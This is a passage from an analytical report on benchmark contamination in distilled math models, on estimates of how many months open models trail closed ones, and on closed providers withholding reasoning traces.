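| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Released before AIME 2025* | | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 20.0% | −8.9 | 11.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 49.2% | −20.5 | 31.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 60.0% | −12.6 | 33.3% |
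| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 55.0% | −15.0 | 33.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 70.0% | −9.8 | 41.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 16.0% | 3.3% | −12.7 | 1.7% |
| o1 (closed) | 79.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 | 48.3% |
| *Released after AIME 2025* | | | | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.4% | 70.0% | −10.4 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.7% | 80.8% | −4.9 | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 92.0% | 87.5% | −4.5 | 82.5% |

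The four distilled models lost 14 points on average, while o1 gained slightly. Smaller models also tended to lose a larger share of their scores. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model lost 31%, the 32-billion-parameter one 17% and R1 12%. Contamination may not fully explain this pattern, since a slightly harder set of problems also lowers weak models' scores more than strong models'.

MathArena scored the 32-billion-parameter student at 60.0% on AIME 2025, about 10 points above the Qwen Team's figure, which would put the student about 30 points behind o1. With MathArena's figures, the student's gap to o1 grew from 6.6 points on AIME 2024 to 21.7 on AIME 2025. Of the 15 extra points, 2.8 came from the student falling further behind R1 and 12.3 from R1 falling behind o1. R1 led o1 by 0.6 points on AIME 2024 but trailed it by 11.7 on AIME 2025. The gap therefore grew mainly because DeepSeek's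 students inherited a deficit from R1 that did not show in the AIME 2024 scores.

Each contest has 30 problems, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. By MathArena's formula, the 2025 scores have margins of error of about 9 points for the student and 7 for o1. On HMMT 2025, which was also new to all these models, the student trailed o1 by 15 points and R1 by just over half that.

### Memorised problems in Qwen2.5

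A strange result from 2025 raised the suspicion that Qwen2.5 in particular had seen test problems in training. Reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random, but did little for Llama models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any training would bring out its ability, or it might have already seen the tests.

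One test for memorised problems is to cut off the end of each problem and have the model continue the text. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. From the same words, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a May 2025 test released after both models, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

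The team also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depend heavily on the age of the test:

| Test | Whole problem | First 60% | First 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 72.2% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 7.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

On AIME 2024, the model answered four of 30 problems correctly whether it saw all of each problem or less than half. On AIME 2025, it answered five correctly when it saw all of each problem and none when it saw 60%.

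Wu and colleagues contrast the 53.6% on MATH-500 with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the comparison is unfair because this Llama is a base model that solved only 1.6% of the problems even when given them in full. The chat version solved 43.6% of the full problems, and still solved 15.0% when given only the first 60% of each problem. It may have memorised some of them too, or guessed the missing text. The word-for-word completions are better evidence of memorisation, because they don't depend on mathematical ability.

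Newer Qwen models have the same problem. The longer version of *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes results for Qwen3 base models, which also completed many problems from the first 60%:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, after post-training | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

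Larger models memorised more, so this kind of contamination probably helps large open models at least as much as small ones. It can't easily explain why small distilled models score close to their teachers.

The last row suggests that a finished model may pass a memorisation test and still be contaminated. The finished 14-billion-parameter model hardly ever completed a problem, although it presumably hadn't forgotten them all. Post-training teaches a model to answer its user instead of continuing the user's text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that detection scores mostly fell after reinforcement learning, even on clean data.

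### Why random rewards can raise a score

In the main version of their experiment, Wu and colleagues gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose noticeably, while the score of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B barely changed or fell.

Much of this improvement came from recovering accuracy lost to the test format, not from better mathematics. The team tested the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a chat template, the fixed wording that marks the user's and the model's turns in a conversation. The model had not learned to use one. It scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it, and training on random rewards brought its score most of the way back to the higher figure.

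Random rewards can still change a model because the training algorithm discourages any token's probability from moving more than 20% in one update. On average, training pushes the probability back up if it falls below that range and back down if it rises above it. These pushes balance for a token that starts at 0.5, since its probability can cross either limit, 0.4 or 0.6. But if a token starts at 0.85, only the upward push can act on it, because its probability can fall below 0.68 but can't rise above the upper limit of 1.02, which is greater than 1. Training on random rewards therefore makes tokens that were already likely even more likely, which would include those in memorised answers.

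To see what happens without memorised answers, the team generated new arithmetic problems, such as 18² ÷ (34/8) + 89/4 − (49/9) × (56/4) + 62². The problems take from 1 to 20 steps, and there are 1,000 of each length. Few attempts get every decimal right, so the team gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here, a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 50 and the model gives 50.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.004, or about 0.80.

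With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems of 5 and 10 steps and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, while reversed rewards caused performance to collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. This goes further than the evidence allows, because their control, long arithmetic problems, differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. A model may assign high probability to its next token in a familiar kind of algebra problem, even one it has not seen, and much lower probability to the digits in a long calculation. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have been a better control.

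Other researchers also disagree about what causes the effect of random rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes it to memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes random rewards as mainly changing how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible tokens, and its training problems came from none of the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. The direct evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised tests doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

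### What this means for distilled students

Many of the small models in earlier sections started from Qwen2.5, including VibeThinker-3B, four of DeepSeek's six student models and most of those from Li and colleagues. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself.

That base model averaged 14% on AIME 2024 over 16 attempts when given only the first 40% of each problem. Recall could therefore account for about 14 of the student's 55.5 points on that contest. The contribution could be smaller, because the student might have solved some of those problems without recall, or larger, if distillation made it recall problems that the test missed.

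Qwen2.5's memorisation of test problems can't be the main reason the distilled models scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model lost 15.0 points, more than the 12.6 lost by the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. When given the first 60% of each AIME 2024 problem, Llama 3.1 8B couldn't complete any of them, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama may have memorised more. The distilled models shared a teacher and a set of training problems, so contamination in either is a more likely cause, along with differences between the two contests.

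Contamination also distorts comparisons less when both models have the same base. For example, answers memorised by Qwen2.5-32B should help both a version trained by distillation and one trained by reinforcement learning, but they can distort a comparison between either version and o1.

### Filters and closed models

The usual filter for removing test problems from training data, like the Weibo team's, only looks for shared strings of words, so it can miss problems that have been translated, reworded or given different numbers. Developers usually defend their scores by citing this filtering.

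Even a new contest can contain problems similar to ones already online. The first problem of AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, those numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Balunovic and colleagues found a question on Quora that asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The mathematics is the same, but a filter that looks for matching text would find hardly any words in common. The team found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems online, though these were mostly easy ones that made little difference to the results.

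Closed models may be contaminated as well. Balunovic and colleagues found signs of contamination in most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about five problems on the 2024 AIME but only one on the 2025 AIME. If memorization raises the scores of a small model and a closed one equally, the gap between them doesn't change. The extent of contamination is less certain for closed models because outsiders can't run the cut-off test on their base models.

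### New problems in 2026

By 2026, small models were doing well even on new contests. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on HMMT '26 Feb* (2026) and its companion list for AIME 2026 include four small models:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30B | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| ZAYA1-8B | 8B | 89.1% | 71.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32B | 78.9% | 50.6% |
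| Arcee Trinity Mini | 26B | 59.6% | 36.9% |

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025, about two months before AIME 2026, so it can't have trained on the contest's problems. It scored 1.6 points below the 91.7% that Xu and colleagues list for Gemini 3 Pro, and 5 points below Claude Opus 4.5. Both closed models also came out before the contest. A year earlier, the best small distilled model trailed o1 by about 22 points on the then-new AIME.

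Scores also vary widely among models of similar size. OLMo has slightly more parameters than Nemotron but scored 25 points lower on HMMT. Wizwand collects published scores instead of running the tests itself, so some of the differences may come from the test settings.

VibeThinker-3B came out after both contests, so the LeetCode test is better evidence of how it does on new problems.

MathArena has since retired its contests because of saturation and contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues now write questions each month from recent mathematics papers and drop each question after three months. In the August 2026 set, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem. Models can run code but can't search the web, where they might find the source paper.

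The team reports detailed scores for five current models, none of them small. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 64.9% on the August questions with a definite answer, 64.2% on September's and 45.7% on October's. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5%, 91.5% and 90.4%. Kimi's lower October score might mean that it had seen some of the older material, but with about 50 questions a month, chance could also explain much of the drop. The team reports that a model's scores are almost always very consistent between questions from before and after its release.

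The gap between open and closed models is even wider on proofs of new results. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems, and thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. A system built on the large open model Kimi K3 solved none, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. The reviewers judged the Kimi K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025. This implies a longer lag than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks.

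### How much of the closeness was memory

AIME 2024 understated the gap between o1 and the distilled models released in January 2025, and contamination could explain up to about 15 points of that understatement. Part of it must come from chance and from differences between the contests, and most of it is in the gap between o1 and R1 rather than the gap between R1 and the distilled models.

The best small models of 2026 score close to closed frontier models on contests that require only a final answer, and memorization explains little of this. Nemotron 3 Nano nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro on problems that neither could have seen in training. Memorization does not explain the large gaps on research mathematics either, since those problems were equally new to the models being compared.

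## How many months open models trail closed ones

A lag in months can be compared across very different tests, such as chemistry questions and programming tasks. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and their estimates ranged from about two to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests they chose and how they decided that an open model had caught up. Nearly all the estimates are for the largest open models. Small models trail by more, and far fewer measurements cover them.

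### Starting and stopping the clock

The threshold method is the simplest way to measure a lag. It counts the time from the day a closed model first reaches a chosen score on a test, such as 50%, to the day an open model does. Repeating this at every 5 percentage points gives several lags per test.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and it crossed several benchmark thresholds. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, crossed several of the same thresholds, so the lag on each of those was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

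Open models still lagged on at least one other test, WeirdML, a private benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that neither R1 nor any other open model had caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models on it 11 months after o1-preview's release.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks collected about 110 such lags. Few benchmarks test every important model, and a missing one can distort a lag badly. For example, if nobody tested the open model that would have crossed a threshold first, the measured lag is too long because it ends only when a later model crosses. The researchers therefore dropped thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to keep data it had rejected.

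### Looking backward and looking forward

The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 could describe the gap in January 2025 or in September 2024. For January, it is a backward-looking lag, the time since closed models reached the level of the best open model at that date. For September, it is a forward-looking lag, the time open models took to match what was then the best closed model.

The forward-looking lag is often more interesting, but it can't be measured for current closed models until open models catch up. Averaging only the lags that have already ended gives too low a figure. If closed models cross two thresholds in January, and open models reach one in April and the other the following January, the average lag is 7.5 months. A calculation made in June would include only the first lag and give 3 months. The 17-benchmark analysis avoids this problem by using backward-looking lags, each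 dated to the open model's release.

Backward-looking averages over score thresholds can also be longer than the lag of the best open model on the day it comes out, because one model can pass several thresholds at once. For example, if closed models pass 30% in January and 40% in July, and the best open score jumps from 25% to 42% in October, the lag is nine months at the first threshold and three months at the second. The average is six months, although the new model reached the higher threshold only three months late.

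### One index for many tests

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which can be written as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply benchmark scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates these values for all models and benchmarks together. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

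Suppose a is 0.15 and two models score 150 and 158. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, the formula gives them 50% and 77%. On one with a difficulty of 130, it gives them 95% and 98.5%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 27 points on the hard benchmark and about 3 on the easy one, which is why point gaps on single tests are hard to compare.

The index measures broad capability. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may have a low ECI score despite being very good in its own field. A model like VibeThinker-3B would therefore probably trail closed models further on the ECI than in competition mathematics.

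In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though its headline figure is three months. It treated an open model as having caught up if the difference in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) wasn't statistically significant. For instance, DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

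In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested this by repeatedly drawing random samples of the benchmark results and recalculating every model's score. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is lenient because the closed model can be ahead in the other 95%. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

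Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, for example, came out in late January 2026 and has an ECI of 148.2, while GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.0. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.5 hadn't yet caught up with a closed model that was almost six months old. But the error ranges of the two scores mostly overlap (145.1 to 154.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5), so under the lenient rule Kimi K2.5 almost certainly counts as level with GPT-5, and perhaps with newer models too.

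### Comparing the results

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. He measured an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. When Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

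The lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. Lags measured at a model's release are therefore shorter than averages over several months. The table compares the main results for the largest open models.

| Measurement | Period or date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, ECI, lenient rule | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
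| Epoch AI, ECI, lenient rule | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI, strict rule | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private ones | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Raschka's rule is closer to Epoch AI's strict rule than to its lenient one, so the fair comparison is between three months and six. Part of the difference may be due to timing, because Raschka looked at one successful model soon after its release. The choice of index also matters, since *how far do open weights trail the frontier* found that lags plotted from the ECI differed noticeably from those in a widely shared chart based on an Artificial Analysis index.

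The measured lag of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from July 2024, depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the index that Raschka used, it was 71 days behind. On WeirdML, it matched GPT-4, which had come out more than a year earlier.

### Public and private tests

The closed models' lead was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones, the largest difference in the table. The nine public benchmarks included GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and a set of practice AIME papers, and the eight private ones included FrontierMath and WeirdML.

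The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests, or filter test problems out of their training data less thoroughly. Epoch AI also finds that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and gives tuning as a plausible reason. If this is right, the figure from private benchmarks is the better estimate of how far behind open models are on new problems. The 17-benchmark analysis suggests that the lag on real work is even longer, but labels this as speculation.

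The private tests may also differ from the public ones in what they measure. The lag was clearly longer on reasoning tests than in the other categories, but all three reasoning tests were private, so the longer lag could be due to secrecy, the subject, or both.

The data also vary in quality. One independent group ran all the models under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private. On several of the others, many scores came from the developers. The private tests also aren't completely private. OpenAI has access to some FrontierMath problems, and closed models' developers may have seen questions from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, when testers sent them to the models. Both would raise closed models' scores and could make open models' lag on private tests look longer than it is.

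The lags reported for research mathematics vary just as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by four to six months on newly written questions, and the Kimi K3 system in First Proof trailed by at least ten months. By Raschka's combined index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out, so a combined index evidently can't replace a test of proofs.

### Errors that lengthen or shorten the lag

All these estimates count from the date the public gets access to a closed model. Epoch AI and Raschka both note that companies may have better unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that appears to be four months behind is seven months behind what that company can do.

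Faulty hosting, by contrast, makes the lag look longer than it is, especially on private tests. To keep private test questions away from the developers of Chinese open models, testers often run those models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. These companies sometimes introduce subtle bugs that lower a model's scores.

Luck also affects which model crosses a threshold first. Suppose several models would each score 49% on average, but chance moves any single result with a standard deviation of 3 points. One such model has a 37% chance of reaching 50%. If testers run five closed models like this, there is a 90% chance that at least one reaches 50%, compared with 60% for two open models. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so the measured lag tends to start too early and end too late.

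Unreleased models and tuning to public tests make the published lags too short, while faulty hosting and lucky scores make them too long. Nobody has measured how large these errors are, so it isn't safe to assume they cancel out.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The two sets share no benchmarks, so their agreement makes the trend more credible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also describes the gap as widening slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

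But Epoch AI's own figures are weak evidence of a trend. The four-month figure is well within the earlier estimate's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The October study averaged the gap over nearly three years, including a period when open models had caught up completely. The May study covered only five months and used a different procedure.

The gap rose from 7 to 8 ECI points between the two studies, but the figures are on different scales because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in. In October 2025, o3 scored about 144 and GPT-5 scored between 148 and 150, depending on its reasoning setting, a difference of 4 to 6 points. In May 2026, they scored 147.3 and 150.0, a difference of 2.7 points.

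Other measurements suggest a shorter lag. R1 was 130 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, so the recent improvement hasn't reached all developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8 for the first five months of the year. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but it took this figure from Epoch AI's data. Part of the drop may be due to timing, since Mozilla's figure is for a single day, which could fall just after a strong open release.

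In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025, but that two 2026 models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only four to seven months behind (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

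Extending such trends is risky. The lag on Artificial Analysis' main index had been falling since summer 2024, and in June 2026 *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the line to reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't take the prediction seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

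Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to using any single set of benchmarks to compare models across the whole period, because old tests become saturated and new ones are too hard for older models to score on. Studies that combine tests from different eras reduce this problem, but their trends then depend partly on which tests they add.

Since early 2025, most measurements have put the largest open models two to ten months behind closed ones. The estimates differ more between methods than over time, so they don't establish that the gap is growing or shrinking.

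The same lag in months can mean a larger or smaller difference in ability, depending on how fast closed models improve. Mozilla applied this reasoning to measurements by the research group METR, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla estimated that open models lag by about 4.4 months and found that the length of task closed models can handle doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

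### Models that fit on one gaming card

The open models with the shortest lags are very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails closed models by three months, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. That is 80 times as many as a 35-billion-parameter model, and too many to run on a typical home computer.

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag for open models that fit on a single high-end gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. It fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the best scores of any model, then calculated the gap between them instead of using thresholds.

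| Measure | Average lag of small open models |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis' general index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between two models' answers) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. It warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The results fit this warning, because the lag was longest on the one measure based on users' preferences instead of fixed questions. But small models were catching up on that measure, improving by 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for the best models. In August 2025, the best small model listed was 79 points behind GPT-5.

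The lags of individual models on GPQA Diamond are fairly close to the average. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model trailed by less, scoring 62% in January 2025, a little over four months after o1-mini reached the same score.

The study's size limit was generous for reasoning models. Epoch AI assumed that each parameter takes 0.54 bytes when compressed, that the model's working memory for 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 GiB, and that other software needs 2 GiB. An RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB available, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters. But Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the working memory to about 15 GiB. By the same calculation, only about 25 billion parameters would then fit, so DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter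 student would be too large. Compressing the working memory can relax this limit.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, lists no newer study of this kind. Scores from 2026 make a rough update possible:

- On GPQA Diamond, Alibaba reports 89.2% for Qwen3.8 27B, from August 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 91.9% about nine months earlier.
- On Artificial Analysis' general index, Qwen3.5 27B was level with GPT-5 at its medium setting in spring 2026, about eight months after GPT-5's release.
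- On the ECI, Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 at least ten months earlier.

All three lags fall within the original range of 6 to 12 months. Each is a single comparison, and they rely partly on developers' own scores, so they can't show whether the average has changed. They do suggest that small models and frontier models both improved quickly for another year, and that the gap between them didn't narrow much.

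### Dividing the gap

The ECI puts small open, large open and closed models on one scale, so the gap between small and large open models can be measured separately from the gap between open and closed ones. The table shows both gaps for February and April 2026, with Epoch AI's error ranges in brackets.

| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best closed model | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 156.6 (154.4–164.9) | GPT-5.5 Pro: 159.4 (155.8–167.5) |
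| Best large open model | Kimi K2.5: 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | Kimi K2.6: 151.6 (148.4–159.3) |
| Small open model | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 144.9 (141.0–151.4) | Qwen 3.6 Flash: 145.2 (142.5–152.1) |
| Gap from large open to closed | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| Gap from small to large open | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Total gap | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| Share between open and closed | 72% | 55% |

On a general index in February, almost three-quarters of the gap lay between open and closed models, nearly the same share as for the Qwen3 models on GPQA Diamond in 2025. The share was only about a third on AIME 2025, so the split on the general index doesn't carry over to competition mathematics.

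By April, the gap was split more evenly. The best closed model and the best large open model had each gained about 3 points, while the small Qwen model had gained only 0.3. Epoch AI doesn't state the size of Qwen 3.6 Flash, but it is presumably the hosted version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, just as Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI had not yet given an ECI to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model released that month. If it scored higher than Kimi K2.6, more of the gap would lie between small and large open models.

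The error ranges make both divisions approximate. In February, the range for Qwen 3.5 Flash extended from well below its own score to above Kimi K2.5's. With the other two scores fixed, 54% of the gap would fall between open and closed models if Qwen were at the bottom of its range, and all of it would if Qwen matched Kimi.

The ranges for single models probably exaggerate the uncertainty about differences between models. Each recalculation of the index changes all the scores together, so some of the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. The 90% interval for the average gap between open and closed models was 7 to 11 points, which is only 4 points wide, while the ranges for single models are often about 10 points wide. That gap is therefore fairly certain, but the smaller one between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 could be close to zero.

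The second gap is also not due to size alone. Qwen 3.5 Plus, the 397-billion-parameter model from the same family, scored 146.1, only 1.2 points more than the 35-billion-parameter version and 2.1 points less than Kimi K2.5. So more than half of the February gap between the small model and the best large one was the difference between two companies' large models.

On the day Qwen 3.5 Flash was released, it was at least ten months behind closed models under the strict rule, and Kimi K2.5 was six to seven months behind. The lag of open models behind closed ones therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the small model's lag, about the same share as when the gap is measured in points.

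The division may have changed since April, because both small models, such as Qwen3.8 27B, and closed models have improved. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached an ECI of 166 by October 2026, and that two other closed models scored higher.

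## What limits the teachers: hidden reasoning, computing power and data

On Epoch AI's general index in April 2026, the gap between large open models and closed ones made up a little over half of the gap between a small open model and the best closed one. Better distillation from an open teacher can't remove that part. A closed frontier model would be a stronger teacher, but the companies that run these models withhold the reasoning traces and forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Most developers of small models therefore use open teachers. DeepSeek distilled its students from R1, Qwen distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones, and Yan and colleagues distilled their student from gpt-oss-120b.

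Reinforcement learning can make a student better than its teacher, as it probably did for VibeThinker-3B, but only on problems the student sometimes solves. If the open teacher can't write correct traces for a kind of problem, its student starts reinforcement learning with little ability to solve it.

### What closed models show their users

According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, the visible "thinking" text is a summary written by a second model, and no setting returns the original reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models, even the summary is off by default, and the model may refuse a request to repeat its reasoning in the answer. Customers still pay for every reasoning token. OpenAI also charges for reasoning tokens without returning their text.

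Google used to show Gemini's reasoning traces but later hid them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, thinks Google probably did this because it feared distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he adds that the companies' terms of service have long barred customers from using outputs for "competitive purposes", though no company had acted against a small developer.

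These terms also affect American developers. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines Lab began fine-tuning its Inkling model on text generated by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The terms for GPT and Claude would have prohibited using their outputs this way.

### Learning from answers and summaries

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much a student loses when it is trained without the teacher's full traces. They fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on teachers' responses to about 10,000 questions. One teacher was R1, whose traces are public, so they could compare training with and without the traces. The other was OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 mini, for which they used OpenAI's real summaries. For R1, they had another model write summaries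 in the same style. These had a median length of 537 tokens, while R1's full traces averaged 6,131.

| Training data | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| R1's answers and full traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
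| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |

With R1 as the teacher, training on full traces raised the Llama student's score by 17.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.2 on JEEBench. Training on summaries produced about a fifth of each gain. The Qwen student got worse when it trained on answers or summaries, but improved by 15 points on JEEBench when it trained on full traces. Its MATH-500 score barely changed, which fits the evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of that test.

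Students trained on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries score so low that the training must have damaged them. One summary that Zhang and colleagues print contains a plan to "break down the steps clearly" but no calculation. A student that imitates such text may learn to state a plan without carrying it out. The 1.6% on JEEBench therefore doesn't measure how much information the summaries contain.

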